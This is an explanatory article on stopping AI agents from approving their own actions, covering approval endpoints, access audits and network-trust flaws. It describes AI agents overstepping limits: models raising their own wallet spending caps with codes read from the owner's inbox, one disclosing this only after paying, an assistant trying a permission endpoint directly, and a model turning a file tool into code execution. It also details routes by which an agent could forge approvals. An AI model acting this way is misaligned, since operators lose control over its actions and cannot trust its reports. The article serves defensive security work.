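# Keeping the oversight channel out of an AI agent's reach: tokens, operator authority and self-approval

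## The parts of an agent control system and the problem of self-approval

An AI agent is a language model together with the tools, memory and accounts through which it acts. Agents read and send email, edit files, run commands and move money, usually with the authority of the person or company that set them up. Many developers therefore require someone to approve a consequential action before the agent takes it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time.

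The operator is the person entitled to approve, refuse or stop the agent's actions. The oversight channel is the whole path by which a request reaches the operator and the decision returns. This channel is also made of software, such as a web page, a network address or a database record, and is often on the same machine as the agent. If the agent can write the answer into the record, the operator no longer decides anything, even though the log shows an approval. A self-approval is an approval given by the requester or by something the requester controls.

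Preventing self-approval means keeping the oversight channel outside everything the agent can read, write, call or answer. The methods are mostly ordinary computer security. Engineers make callers prove who they are, put secrets where the agent cannot read them, run the approval service under another account or on another machine, and let only the operator give approval. Sometimes they also move the decision to the operator's own device.

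### One held action from proposal to result

The harness is the program that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and pauses it for approval. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, part of the documentation for its Agents SDK (a library for building agents), describes the approval cycle of one harness in enough detail to follow a single action through it.

The documentation gives the example of a tool that cancels a customer's order. The developer marks the tool as needing approval, either for every call or only for calls selected by a function; one sample function requires review only when an email's subject line contains the word "refund". The model then produces a tool call containing the tool's name and its arguments, in this case an order number. This call is only text, and the order does not change until the harness executes it.

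The harness now evaluates the approval rule. If it finds a stored decision for this call, it proceeds without asking the operator. Otherwise it pauses the run and gives the surrounding application a list of pending items, each with the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments, along with enough saved state to continue later. The application asks the operator through whatever interface the developer has built, such as a terminal prompt or a web page. It records the answer in the saved state, and the harness resumes the run where it stopped. If the operator said yes, the tool runs and the order is gone; otherwise the tool does not run.

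The pause can be long, because the application can write the saved state to a database and load it later in a different process. The operator may also never respond. For cybersecurity agents, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to fail closed, which means the system refuses the action when the review times out or becomes unavailable.

Other designs put the hold in a gateway, a service between the agent and the resources it acts on. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Lets a Human Operator Approve Every Network Request* (2026) describes NemoClaw, a gateway that holds each outgoing connection to an unlisted host until the operator approves or denies it in a terminal window. A gateway can catch actions that never pass through the harness as tool calls. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a program that calls a university's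 course-management service directly. The harness's permission rules don't apply to that call, and the operating system could block it but cannot check whether a grade is correct.

Wherever the hold sits, the decision on a pending request is recorded through the approval endpoint, which is a network address or function call. In OpenAI's SDK it is a function called `approve`. In the documented calls, the function takes the pending item and, optionally, an instruction to remember the answer, but nothing that identifies who decided. One of OpenAI's samples loops over the pending items, prints a line for each and approves them all without involving a person. The sample is meant to show the calls, not to serve as a model for a real system, but it works, and the harness cannot distinguish it from an application that put every item to a person. Kodathala and colleagues audited the programming interfaces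 of ten agent runtimes and concluded that none produces a signed approval record an outsider could verify. The runtimes store approvals as plain flags.

### A constructed example: the gateway on port 7000

In a constructed example, a company runs an online shop, and a deployment agent on one of its servers installs new versions of the shop's software. The agent has a shell tool, so it can run commands on that server. A gateway on the same server listens on port 7000; a port is a numbered endpoint where a program accepts network connections. The gateway holds every installation until the operator approves it.

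Suppose the agent proposes to install version 52. The gateway stores the proposal as request 318, marks it as pending and lists it on a web page. The operator reads the entry there and clicks "Approve". The browser then sends `POST /approvals/318` to port 7000 with the decision in the message body. The gateway changes the record to "approved" and installs version 52. POST is the web's standard method for submitting data, and `POST /approvals/{id}` records the decision on the request with that number.

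The first version of the system has two weaknesses. The endpoint has no authentication, so it accepts the message from anyone who can send it. The agent, the gateway and the gateway's database also all run under one operating-system account, so they have the same file permissions.

When the operator clicks, the gateway receives a few lines of text containing the method, the path, the decision, and some headers in which the sending program describes itself. The agent's shell tool can send the same lines, including the headers, so the headers don't prove who sent them. The network address doesn't either if the operator works on the server itself or connects through a tunnel that ends there, because both messages come from the server's own address. The gateway then has no way to tell which message came from a person and which from a model, and neither does someone who reads the log later.

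This can happen without an attacker. If an agent is told to release version 52 and gets an error message that request 318 is pending, it has an ordinary reason to look up how pending requests are resolved. It may find the answer in the gateway's documentation. It can also bypass the endpoint and edit the database through the shared account.

Asking for confirmation more often does not solve the problem. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which researchers acted as attackers against working agents. Someone other than the owner asked an agent for a destructive reset. The agent asked for confirmation and then double-checked, but both confirmations came from that same person in the same conversation.

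### Three questions about a caller

Designers often conflate three separate questions: whether a caller can reach the endpoint, who the caller is, and whether that caller may decide. The first version of the port-7000 gateway checks only whether a caller can connect, so any caller that connects can decide.

The vocabulary for separating the other two is half a century old. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial from 1975, define authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. To authorize is to grant a principal access to something, where a principal is the entity to which a computer system attaches permissions. Reachability is a matter of addresses, cables and firewall rules, and it implies nothing about identity or permission. The answers can come apart in every direction, as they would in a repaired version of the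 example:

| Caller | Can it reach port 7000? | Has the gateway identified it? | May it decide? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator, logged in at the office | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent, sending no credential | yes | no | no |
| Agent, logged in under its own name | yes | yes | no |
| Status display, logged in to list requests | yes | yes | no |
| Operator, travelling, behind a firewall that blocks the port | no | no | yes, once connected and logged in |

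Designers are most likely to miss the case where the agent logs in under its own name. The agent needs a valid login to submit proposals and learn their outcomes. If the gateway checks only for a valid login, the agent's approval passes, and the log correctly records the agent as the approver. A separate rule has to bar the agent from deciding on proposals. OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, documents such a rule. A client can resolve a pending approval only if its credential has a dedicated scope, which is a named permission. The slides from UT Austin draw a similar distinction at the next step, between a valid request and a permitted one. The system should reject a request to publish grades if the agent has no permission to publish them, even if the request is well formed and names real students.

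### Older ideas behind the design

The problem predates language models. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, so it had to defend against users with legitimate access who might write programs to take over the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) based the defence on a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user or program may do. For example, the monitor can let a payroll program read the salary file but not write to it.

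Anderson required the checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run every time, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely. He assessed Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against these requirements. It suspended its memory checks while most of its own code ran, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse. Testers had also defeated its protections in a number of penetration exercises. The port-7000 gateway may well be small enough, but the agent can tamper with it through the shared account. If that account also holds the password for the production system, the agent can install software without going through the gateway.

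Anderson also stated that the reference monitor depends on positive identification of all users at all times and on protected communications between them and the system. The first form of the example provides no identification, so even a flawless monitor in the gateway's place would be checking requests whose senders had not been identified.

Two of the design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder apply directly to approvals. The first, complete mediation, requires a check of authority on every access to every object, so a program that opened a file this morning must pass the check again to open it this afternoon. The principle presupposes a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and it treats reusing the result of an earlier check as suspect. The SDK described above has a setting that allows such reuse by applying one approval to every later call of the same tool in the run.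 This spares the operator many interruptions, but the operator never sees the later calls.

Separation of privilege means requiring two keys to open a lock, as with a bank safe-deposit box. If different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock. When applied to assigning work to people, the principle is called separation of duties. Human approval of an agent's action also requires two keys, the agent's proposal and the operator's decision, but on port 7000 the agent holds both and so can approve its own proposals.

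Logins and permissions alone do not prevent the kind of failure described in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates users' code, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in that same directory and which the user had no permission to change. The operating system checked the compiler's permission rather than the user's, so it allowed the write, and the billing data were lost.

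A confused deputy is a program that, like this compiler, uses its own authority to carry out a request from a party that lacks it. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and itself, with no way to keep them apart. His remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. With capabilities, the user could have directed the compiler only to files the user was entitled to change. Approval services can also contain confused deputies. *CVE-2026-28473*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes an OpenClaw flaw of this class, in which a more privileged internal component passed on approval decisions for callers who lacked permission to approve.

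### The criterion

Kodathala and colleagues base their test for approvals on multi-factor login. A one-time code adds protection to a password only because it comes from somewhere the password thief cannot reach. If the victim types both into the same phishing page, the code adds no protection. By the same test, an approval protects an agent's action only if control of the agent is not enough to produce the approval. They add a second condition, effect binding, which makes an approval valid for only one exact action.

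The paper judges existing runtimes harshly on the first condition. It counts approval code that runs inside the agent's own process as reachable by construction, because it places the runtime and the whole host machine on the agent's side of the boundary. It therefore leaves this case out of its measured results. One could object that a support agent whose only tool cancels orders cannot call the `approve` function. That seems right as long as the tool does nothing else and has no flaw that lets the agent run code. The objection does not apply to a deployment agent with a shell, which can already run code.

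Meeting the criterion does not make an action safe either, since an operator can still approve a harmful action that the screen describes truthfully. But a system that fails it has no working approval step. We can apply the criterion to port 7000 by assuming that a hostile party chooses every command the agent runs, then checking whether those commands can get request 318 approved. In the first form, one message is enough. If the company then puts a password on the endpoint but keeps it in a configuration file that the shared account can read, the hostile party needs two commands instead of one.

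## What an agent can reach, directly and indirectly

To find gaps like the readable password file on port 7000, an assessor needs a list of everything the agent can reach, which is usually much longer than the list of tools the developer gave it.

Kodathala and colleagues define an agent's reach to include its process's memory, the model's context (the text the model is working from), every tool the agent can call, every output it reads, every surface it reads or writes (including its chat with the user), the machine it runs on, and any credential stored there. By this definition, a developer who gives an agent a shell to install software also gives it access to the shell account's files, the programs that account may start, and the connections the machine may open.

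Karp (2026), writing on a mailing list about capabilities, distinguishes permission from authority. Someone with permission to call a service that updates a database in response also has the authority to make that update. An agent's reach depends on its authority, so a list of its permissions will miss the database.

*CreepScope* (2026), a paper on measuring excess authority in agents, makes a similar distinction between G, the authority someone has explicitly granted to an agent, and A, the authority the agent could exercise through its active credentials. G and A are equal in the paper's simulator, which has no credentials or delegation paths to follow, but the paper recommends auditing them separately in production systems. The two differ greatly on the port-7000 server.

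### Six ways an approval can fail

Kodathala and colleagues divide an approval mechanism into a prompt the user sees, a response the user gives, and a check that decides whether the action may run. They imagine an adversary who controls exactly what the agent can reach, and name six ways the mechanism can fail against that adversary. The examples here are constructed.

| The approval is | if the agent can | Example |
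| --- | --- | --- |
| readable | observe or reconstruct a response that the check accepts | The service emails a code to the operator, and the agent reads the inbox. |
| forgeable | compute such a response without the operator | The operator's phone generates login codes from a secret, and a copy of the secret is on the agent's machine. |
| answerable | use the channel on which the response arrives | The service waits for a "yes" in a chat and accepts it from anyone there, including the agent. |
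| overlayable | control what the operator sees, other than through the details of the action itself | The agent writes the summary on the approval page and leaves out one of the recipients. |
| substitutable | use the approval of one action to run another | The operator approves version 52, and the agent changes the stored request to version 53 before the gateway acts on it. |
| replayable | use one approval twice, or in another session | The operator approves one refund, and the agent submits the same approval again. |

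Kodathala and colleagues call a mechanism "single-factor with respect to the agent" if it has any one of these failures. An agent that can read, forge or answer a confirmation can approve its own actions without the operator. With an overlay, a substitution or a replay, the operator does click, but the click doesn't authorize what happens next.

Even a strong credential such as a passkey, a cryptographic login key stored on a person's phone or computer, gives no independence from the agent if it is on the agent's own machine.

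### The audit

The definition of reach can be turned into a procedure:

1. List what the agent holds at the start: tools, accounts, credentials, files and network connections.
2. Add whatever each item, or each combination of items, opens.
3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass adds nothing.
4. Ask whether the set now contains anything the approval check would accept, or any means of changing, disabling or avoiding the check.

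R₀ is the starting set, and each pass produces Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ {x : some subset of Rₙ opens x}. The set can only grow and the inventory is finite, so the procedure stops after at most as many passes as there are items in the inventory. The order in which the assessor takes the items does not affect the final set.

Step 2 mentions combinations because some kinds of access require several things at once. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, a company preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out that an ordinary graph of who can reach what cannot represent this. It treats a login that needs both a password and a code the same as one that accepts either. An assessor who follows each link in the graph separately will therefore either raise a false alarm about the password alone or miss the path that opens once the agent has both.

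The preprint also treats two components as one trust domain if, under the threat model, they share administration, updates, keys or exposure to compromise. Two approval services therefore count as one if the same administrator account can change both. The method includes exceptional powers such as updates, recovery and overrides, which designers tend to leave off their diagrams. When Wu and colleagues applied it to a model of their own company's protocol, the ordinary route to an action required five trust domains to take part, but a route that began by replacing a certificate required only three. An assessor should likewise audit an approval service's "forgotten password" link as well as its login page.

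Choosing the starting set takes judgement. For an agent with only a few narrow tools, it makes sense to run the audit twice, once from the tools alone and once with the host machine added. If an approval path appears only in the second run, the agent can't reach it unless the sandbox fails.

The assessor should also list each tool by what it can do, not by its name. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which an early version of the model used a tool intended only for editing files to gain the ability to run arbitrary code. An audit that listed this tool as "edits files" would have missed that route to running code.

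### The audit on port 7000

Suppose the company has now protected the endpoint with a token, a secret string that must accompany every decision. The browser on the operator's own laptop has one copy. The gateway has another in its configuration file, which is in the home directory of the account it shares with the agent. The gateway's database is in the same directory.

| Pass | Added to the agent's reach | By way of |
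| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | shell under the shared account | the company's own set-up |
| 1 | home directory; connection to port 7000 | shell |
| 2 | configuration file; database | home directory |
| 3 | token | configuration file |
| 3 | power to mark request 318 as approved | database |
| 4 | a decision that the endpoint accepts | token and connection together |

The agent can get an approval in two ways, by using the token in the configuration file or by editing the database, and most of the obvious fixes block only one. If the company removes the token from the file, the agent can still edit the database. If a firewall blocks the agent from port 7000, the agent can still edit the database but can no longer submit proposals.

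Both routes depend on the shell's access to the home directory. If the company runs the gateway under its own account and closes that account's directory to the agent, the agent can no longer reach the configuration file, the token or the database. It can still connect to port 7000, as it must, but it has nothing the endpoint would accept as a decision. This assumes that the agent's account has no administrator rights, which would reopen the directory.

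*CreepScope* offers a way to choose which links to cut. It defines excess as the authority an agent can reach minus the smallest set of permissions the current step requires. The deployment agent needs its shell and a connection to the gateway, but it never needs the gateway's directory, so the company can cut the link to that directory without losing any function.

When an agent needs to do something that requires a credential, an intermediary can hold the credential for it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs where a custodian keeps the secret, checks that the agent's grant covers the request, and carries out the operation itself. The agent never sees anything it could reuse. But in Karp's terms the agent still has authority over whatever the custodian will do at its request, so the audit must also cover the custodian, and the custodian must not have the power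 to approve.

### Reach that designers forget

Access to an inbox gives access to every account that sends login codes or password-reset links to it. An agent that sorts the operator's mail may be able to log in to the approval service as the operator, even though nobody listed that service among its tools.

Chat accounts have a related weakness, because a name in a chat is easy to copy. Kodathala and colleagues recount two more cases from *Agents of Chaos*. In one, someone changed their Discord display name to the owner's and opened a private channel. The agent took this person for the owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access. In the other, two agents rightly distrusted a suspicious email, but then checked it by asking the owner's Discord account to confirm its own identity, though that account might also have been compromised.

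Browsers stay logged in to many services at once. Breckenridge and colleagues note that an agent driving such a browser may be able to open the owner's email, so it may also get the codes that websites send there as an independent check. They add that banks cannot distinguish an agent the customer authorised from one acting on its own, and have begun to block agents or limit them to read-only access. Command-line logins also persist. Circle, which offers cryptocurrency wallets for agents, documents 28-day sessions, with the session secrets stored in the operating system's keychain (its protected store for passwords). The assessor has to check whether an agent on the same machine can use such a session, which depends on the account the agent runs under.

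Logs and backups are copies, often with looser permissions than the originals. Suppose the company has moved the gateway to its own account, but the gateway logs each incoming request in full. If the agent reads this log to find out why an installation failed, it gets the operator's token again. A nightly backup of the gateway's directory also exposes the token if it ends up on a disk the agent can read. Write access to saved state causes a different problem, because restoring an earlier state of a run can let an action run twice on one approval. This happened in five of the runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues tested.

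Pausing the harness stops the model, but it doesn't necessarily stop programs the agent started earlier. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that one of these programs could supply an approval while the model is suspended, and that an agent with write access to the gate's configuration could switch the gate off. The audit should treat every process under the agent's account as part of the agent.

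An agent can also extend its reach through other agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among several others. The orchestrator gives a sub-agent a partial description of the task, and the sub-agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The tool's login check succeeds, although nothing connects the call to what the user authorised. The paper argues that authority should narrow at each step, so that an agent asked only to summarise documents does not inherit the right to change them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes some credentials that enforce this cryptographically, so an agent can pass them on with fewer permissions but never with more. Without such a limit, the assessor should assume that one agent's reach includes whatever a second agent will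 do when asked. This matters most if the second agent is allowed to give approvals.

### An experiment with agent wallets

An audit shows that a path exists, but not whether an agent will take it. Breckenridge and colleagues tested this on Circle's wallets, which let an agent make payments in USDC, a digital currency tied to the US dollar. The owner can cap the agent's spending. According to Circle's documentation, setting a spending policy triggers an emailed one-time code to confirm the change. The code is meant to involve the owner in the decision, but in this experiment the agent could read the owner's inbox.

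The agent had an email tool, a web tool and a wallet holding 10 USDC, with a cap of 0.01 USDC per payment and per day. Its standing instructions were to obey only the user, to treat emails as data, and to stop and ask if a request conflicted with the user's constraints. No task mentioned the cap or how to change it. The researchers ran ten models from five families (Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT, Gemini and Claude) 20 times in each of three settings, for a total of 600 runs.

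| Task | Attacker's part | Result, counting models that did it at least once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay three invoices of 0.01 USDC each | none | 9 of 10 raised their own cap |
| The same | an email encourages the agent to raise the cap | 7 of 10 raised their own cap |
| Summarise the inbox | emails impersonate the user and request a payment | 5 of 10 raised the cap and paid the attacker |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that never tried to raise the cap when there was no attacker. It paid what the cap allowed and reported the remaining invoices to the user. In one published run, Claude Sonnet 5 raised its daily cap to 5 USDC, although the three invoices totaled 0.03 USDC. It told the user about the change only in its final report, after the payments had gone out.

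Two models in the payment task, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, raised the cap less often when the attacker's email was present, because they flagged it as a likely attack and deferred to the user. In the summary task, the Qwen and DeepSeek models often paid the attacker, Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in one run, and the newer Gemini, GPT and Claude models mostly resisted.

Breckenridge and colleagues found no strong correlation between a model's capability and how often it raised the cap. With ten models, the study could have detected only a strong correlation, and in the summary task the newer Gemini did better than the older one. Still, for the payment task without an attacker, the finding means a gate that seems to work with one model may stop working when the user switches to another, even a more capable one.

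The experiment used a real product and real money, and products that combine email access with other tools are common. It is good evidence that agents will get the approval themselves if they have a way to, even without any hostile instruction. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers built the payment task so that the cap would block it, and they told the agent that it was running without human supervision, so it had little reason to expect an answer if it stopped to ask. The wallet tool included ready-made functions for raising the limit and submitting the code, so the agent didn't have to work out how to do either. The sums were around a cent, and a model might be less likely to do this with a thousand dollars.

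The table also doesn't distinguish a model that raised its cap once in 20 runs from one that did so every time. Twenty runs without an increase are too few to rule out the behaviour, since a model that raises its cap in one run out of ten would still get through 20 runs without doing so about 12 per cent of the time. In the two settings with an attacker, the researchers revised the emails until they found versions that worked across many models, so those results describe a moderately determined attacker rather than everyday spam. They tested only Circle's wallets, though they report that other providers use similar designs.

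The researchers disclosed the results to Circle on 22 September 2026. An older copy of Circle's guide said that an agent with access to the inbox could authenticate on the owner's behalf and perform every wallet operation, but it did not advise against granting that access. The guide now tells users never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email account, and to enter the code themselves.

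Breckenridge and colleagues consider the warning sensible, but object that it relies on the user to maintain the separation and doesn't change the approval process. They would rather move the approval to a trusted device, and prove that no protocol is secure if everything between the person and the service passes through a machine the agent controls. In the audit's terms, a user who follows the warning removes the inbox from the starting set, but a saved password or a signed-in browser can still put it back on a later pass.

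## Why access to a port is not permission to decide

The deployment agent has to connect to port 7000 to submit its proposals, so any audit will find that the agent can reach the port. The gateway therefore has to distinguish the agent's messages from the operator's. Many local services don't make this distinction and accept any request that arrives from the right place, on the assumption that only the owner could have sent it.

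### What a network address proves

A program connecting to a web service normally exchanges a few messages with it before any data flows. The program has to receive the service's replies to complete this exchange, so its address is usually genuine. But the address shows only where the replies go, which may be a router shared by a whole office or a server running hundreds of programs for several users.

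The loopback address, 127.0.0.1 (also called localhost), always refers to the machine itself. A service accepts connections only on the addresses it binds to. If the gateway binds to 127.0.0.1, another computer in the office can't connect to it directly, but every process on the server can, whichever account it runs under. That includes the agent's shell and any command the shell starts.

This arrangement was more reasonable when the programs on a machine mostly did what its user told them. An agent runs on the user's machine but picks its own commands, sometimes after reading text that a stranger wrote.

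A web server in front of the gateway also makes remote callers look local, as the operator's tunnel does in the port-7000 example, because every request it forwards seems to come from the loopback address 127.0.0.1. A rule that lets local callers skip the login would then let everyone who can reach the web server skip it.

Containers, which are groups of processes that the operating system isolates from the rest, are a partial exception. Inside a container, 127.0.0.1 usually refers to the container itself, so an agent there can't use that address to reach a gateway outside. It can if someone starts the container with the host machine's network, as developers sometimes do for convenience.

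### How a web page reaches a local service

The operator's browser runs on the operator's machine, so it can connect to services there. It also runs code from every website the operator opens. Browsers restrict this code with the same-origin policy, under which a script from one origin normally cannot read responses from another. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address.

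The same-origin policy is weaker protection for an approval endpoint than it sounds. Browsers send some kinds of cross-origin request without first checking with the other server, and only stop the script from reading the response. If the request is an approval, the harm is done when it arrives. For other kinds of request, the browser first checks whether the server accepts them from that origin. Developers often configure the server to accept every origin to avoid trouble during testing, which lets any website send it commands and read the results.

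DNS rebinding gets around the policy even when the rules are strict. DNS translates host names into network addresses, and the browser identifies an origin by its name, not its address. Whoever controls a domain can point its name to a public server first and to the visitor's machine later. The browser treats both as the same site, so it lets the page talk to the local service.

An agent may not need to be on the gateway's machine to send an approval. If it can publish a page or send a link that the operator opens, the operator's browser may deliver the request for it. Requiring a login doesn't prevent this on its own, because the browser may attach the operator's login to the request. The browser then acts as a confused deputy, and the gateway receives a properly authenticated approval.

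### Two flaws and an anecdote

MCP Inspector is Anthropic's developer tool for testing MCP servers, programs that offer tools and data to AI applications through the Model Context Protocol. It has a page in the developer's browser and a local proxy that passes on the page's commands and can start other programs on the machine. According to *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry in OSV's database of open-source software flaws, versions before 0.14.1 had no authentication between the page and the proxy, so any caller that could get a request to the proxy could run commands. The entry rates the severity 9.4 out of 10.

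The security company Tenable found that the proxy listened on all of the machine's network addresses and accepted requests from any origin, so both a neighbouring computer and a website could use it. MCP Inspector's instructions warned against exposing the proxy to untrusted networks, but *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) reported that a website could use even a proxy that listened only on localhost. Since version 0.14.1, the proxy by default requires a token that it prints on the developer's console, listens only on localhost, and accepts browser requests only from the Inspector's own page.

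The other flaw was in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. According to *CVE-2026-22812* (2026) in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), versions before 1.0.216 automatically started a web server that required no authentication. Any process on the machine could use the server to run shell commands with the user's privileges, and so could any website, because the cross-origin rules were permissive. OSV's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 8.8, and version 1.0.216 fixed it.

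The two scores use different versions of the severity scale, so comparing them doesn't show which flaw is more severe. Both are also for an attack over the network that needs the user to do something, such as open a web page, so they are a poor measure of the risk from an agent that is already on the machine.

OpenCode's server also handles approvals. The *Server* page of its documentation lists one call that answers a pending permission request and another that runs a shell command. Like `approve` in OpenAI's SDK, the answering call takes nothing that identifies the sender. The server binds to 127.0.0.1 by default, and the password is optional. Without a password, the server has no documented way to distinguish the user's answer from one sent by a command the agent started.

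Neither vulnerability entry reports an agent using the flaw to approve its own action, but a test described in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* suggests that an agent might try. Product leader Vivek Vuppala recalls testing an enterprise assistant that could file access requests. Within seconds of a tester mentioning that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the access request and tried the permission endpoint directly, although nobody had told it to.

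This is an anecdote. Vuppala doesn't name the company or the model, and he doesn't say whether the attempt worked or how often the team saw it. But the anecdote fits the wallet experiment by Breckenridge and colleagues, where most models raised their own spending cap just to finish paying invoices.

### The zero-trust principle

Network engineers faced the same problem on a larger scale. Companies used to put a firewall around the office network and trust everything inside it, so an intruder who got past the firewall could move around freely. In 2004 the Jericho Forum publicised the idea of limiting how much trust depends on network location. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust" for the approach that grew out of it.

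*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), from the US standards institute NIST, states, "Network location alone does not imply trust." A request from the company's own network has to meet the same security requirements as a request from anywhere else. Access to one resource also doesn't automatically give access to another, so the agent's right to submit proposals would not extend to deciding on them.

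Rose and colleagues compare a trusted network to an airport, where all the passengers, crew and staff in the boarding area count as trusted because they have passed a security checkpoint. The checkpoint cannot apply further rules to people who have passed it, so they want the trusted area to be as small as possible, with the check close to whatever it protects. For port 7000, the trusted area is the whole server, and the agent is already inside it. The gateway therefore has to do the check itself before it records a decision.

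NIST wrote the publication for organisations' networks, so applying it to programs on one machine extends its scope. This seems fair, since the publication includes applications and other non-human entities among the parties that request access. Under the publication, location can still be one input to a decision, alongside identity and the state of the device, so a gateway might reasonably refuse the operator's credential when it comes from an unfamiliar network.

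### What the partial remedies leave open

A firewall rule on incoming traffic restricts access much as loopback binding does, except that it can also let in chosen machines, such as the operator's laptop. Every program on that laptop can then connect. Some firewalls can also filter traffic within a machine by the account that sends it. This helps once the agent has its own account, but the company would have to receive proposals and decisions on separate ports so that the agent can still submit proposals.

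Host and Origin checks guard against malicious web pages. A browser puts the host name it is contacting in the Host header and, in most cases that matter here, the origin of the page that sent the request in the Origin header. Scripts in the page can't change either header. After DNS rebinding, the Host header still contains the attacker's domain name, so the gateway can reject the request. But a program that isn't a browser can set both headers to any value.

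OSV's *CVE-2026-55837* shows the difference between access and permission in dbt-mcp, a program that connects AI applications to the data service dbt. The program accepted any Host header, so a website could use DNS rebinding to obtain the user's access tokens. A Host check stops that attack, but another process on the same machine could still request the tokens directly.

An Origin check also fails if hostile code runs in the trusted page, because that code's requests carry the right origin. Three months after the first MCP Inspector entry, OSV's *GHSA-g9hg-qhmf-q45m* (2025) described such a flaw, with a severity of 8.6, that let an untrusted MCP server run its own script in the Inspector's page. Version 0.16.6 fixed the flaw.

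A Unix socket is a connection point that appears as a file instead of a numbered port. On Linux, file permissions control which accounts may connect to it, and ordinary web pages can't open one. The gateway can also get the caller's peer credentials, which are its account and process number, from the operating system. The caller doesn't write these, so they are much better evidence than a header. The gateway can then accept proposals from the agent's account and decisions only from the operator's.

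Peer credentials, though, identify an account, not a person. If the agent and the gateway share an account, as in the first version of the port-7000 system, the credentials can't distinguish the agent from anything else running under that account. If the operator also uses it, the agent's approvals look the same as the operator's. An agent with administrator rights can act as any account. If a web server forwards the operator's clicks to the socket, the operating system reports the web server's account, so the web server has to establish who clicked.

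Mutual TLS works between machines. TLS is the encryption behind secure web addresses, and normally only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, the caller also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. This shows that the caller can use the key, but not that a person is present. A gateway that accepts any valid certificate will also accept the agent's own, which the agent may need for submitting proposals. If the operator's certificate is in a browser, the browser may use it for a request triggered by another page, so the Origin check is still necessary.

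The table shows how each remedy works on its own against three unwanted callers, assuming the operator's browser can connect to the gateway directly or through a tunnel.

| Remedy | A program on another machine | A hostile page in the operator's browser | The agent's shell on the server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loopback binding | kept out | gets in | gets in |
| Firewall on incoming traffic | kept out, unless its address is on the list | gets in | gets in |
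| Host and Origin checks | gets in | kept out | gets in |
| Unix socket with peer credentials | kept out | kept out | kept out of decisions if it has its own account |
| Mutual TLS | kept out without an accepted key | may get in | kept out of decisions if it can't use the operator's key and its own doesn't allow them |

### Hidden ports and blocked networks

Putting an endpoint on a random port isn't enough to keep an agent from calling it, because there are only 65,535 possible ports. A program that tries a thousand a second gets through all of them in about 66 seconds. At the same rate, trying every possible value of a random 128-bit token would take around 10²⁸ years. An agent with a shell seldom needs to guess the port anyway, because operating systems commonly let ordinary users list the ports on which programs are listening.

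The operator's own software also has to find the port, so something has to publish it. OpenChamber's *OpenCode Server*, the documentation for an application that works with OpenCode, describes how the application finds a shared OpenCode service by reading its address and password from a file. An agent that can read the same file learns both. A random port is a small obstacle for a hostile web page, which can't list the machine's ports and has to search for the right one, but the port isn't a credential.

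A stronger objection is that the company could block the agent's network access and leave the endpoint open. This may well work for the support agent whose only tool cancels orders. But a deployment agent needs some network access to do its job, so the block will have exceptions. The block will also miss any tool that runs elsewhere. For example, if the harness fetches web pages for the agent, the request comes from the harness, which may be allowed to connect to port 7000.

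Even a perfect block on the agent leaves the endpoint open to other callers, such as a web page in the operator's browser, a second agent on the same server, or a colleague's buggy script. One careless firewall change would also let the agent reach the endpoint again, probably without anyone noticing. The block is still worth having as a second layer, because the agent then has to get past both the block and the authentication.

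### What port 7000 should answer

In the repaired system, each caller has its own credential, and the gateway checks it before processing a decision. The gateway takes the caller's identity from that credential and ignores any name in the message. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) applies the same rule to an assistant that can add a recovery email to an account. The code compares the account's owner with the user of the authenticated session, so an attacker who controls the whole conversation still can't get past the check.

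HTTP, the protocol of the web, has a separate status code for each kind of refusal:

| Who sends `POST /approvals/318` | Answer | Request 318 afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A caller with no credential or an invalid one | 401 | still pending |
| The agent, with its own valid credential | 403 | still pending |
| The operator, with a valid credential | 200 | approved |

The official label of 401, "Unauthorized", is confusing because the code means that the gateway could not authenticate the caller. The caller can try again with a valid credential. The code 403, "Forbidden", means that the gateway could interpret the request but refuses it. The agent gets a 403 however often it repeats the call, because its credential lacks the approval scope.

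A tester should check the stored record as well as the returned code, since a badly written gateway could save the decision and then return an error. Biometric Update's article includes such a test. The agent tries to grant the access directly, with a properly logged-in user and an urgent deadline, and the tester confirms that the application refuses and that the user's permissions haven't changed. Vuppala also wants the refused call recorded in a log the agent cannot edit.

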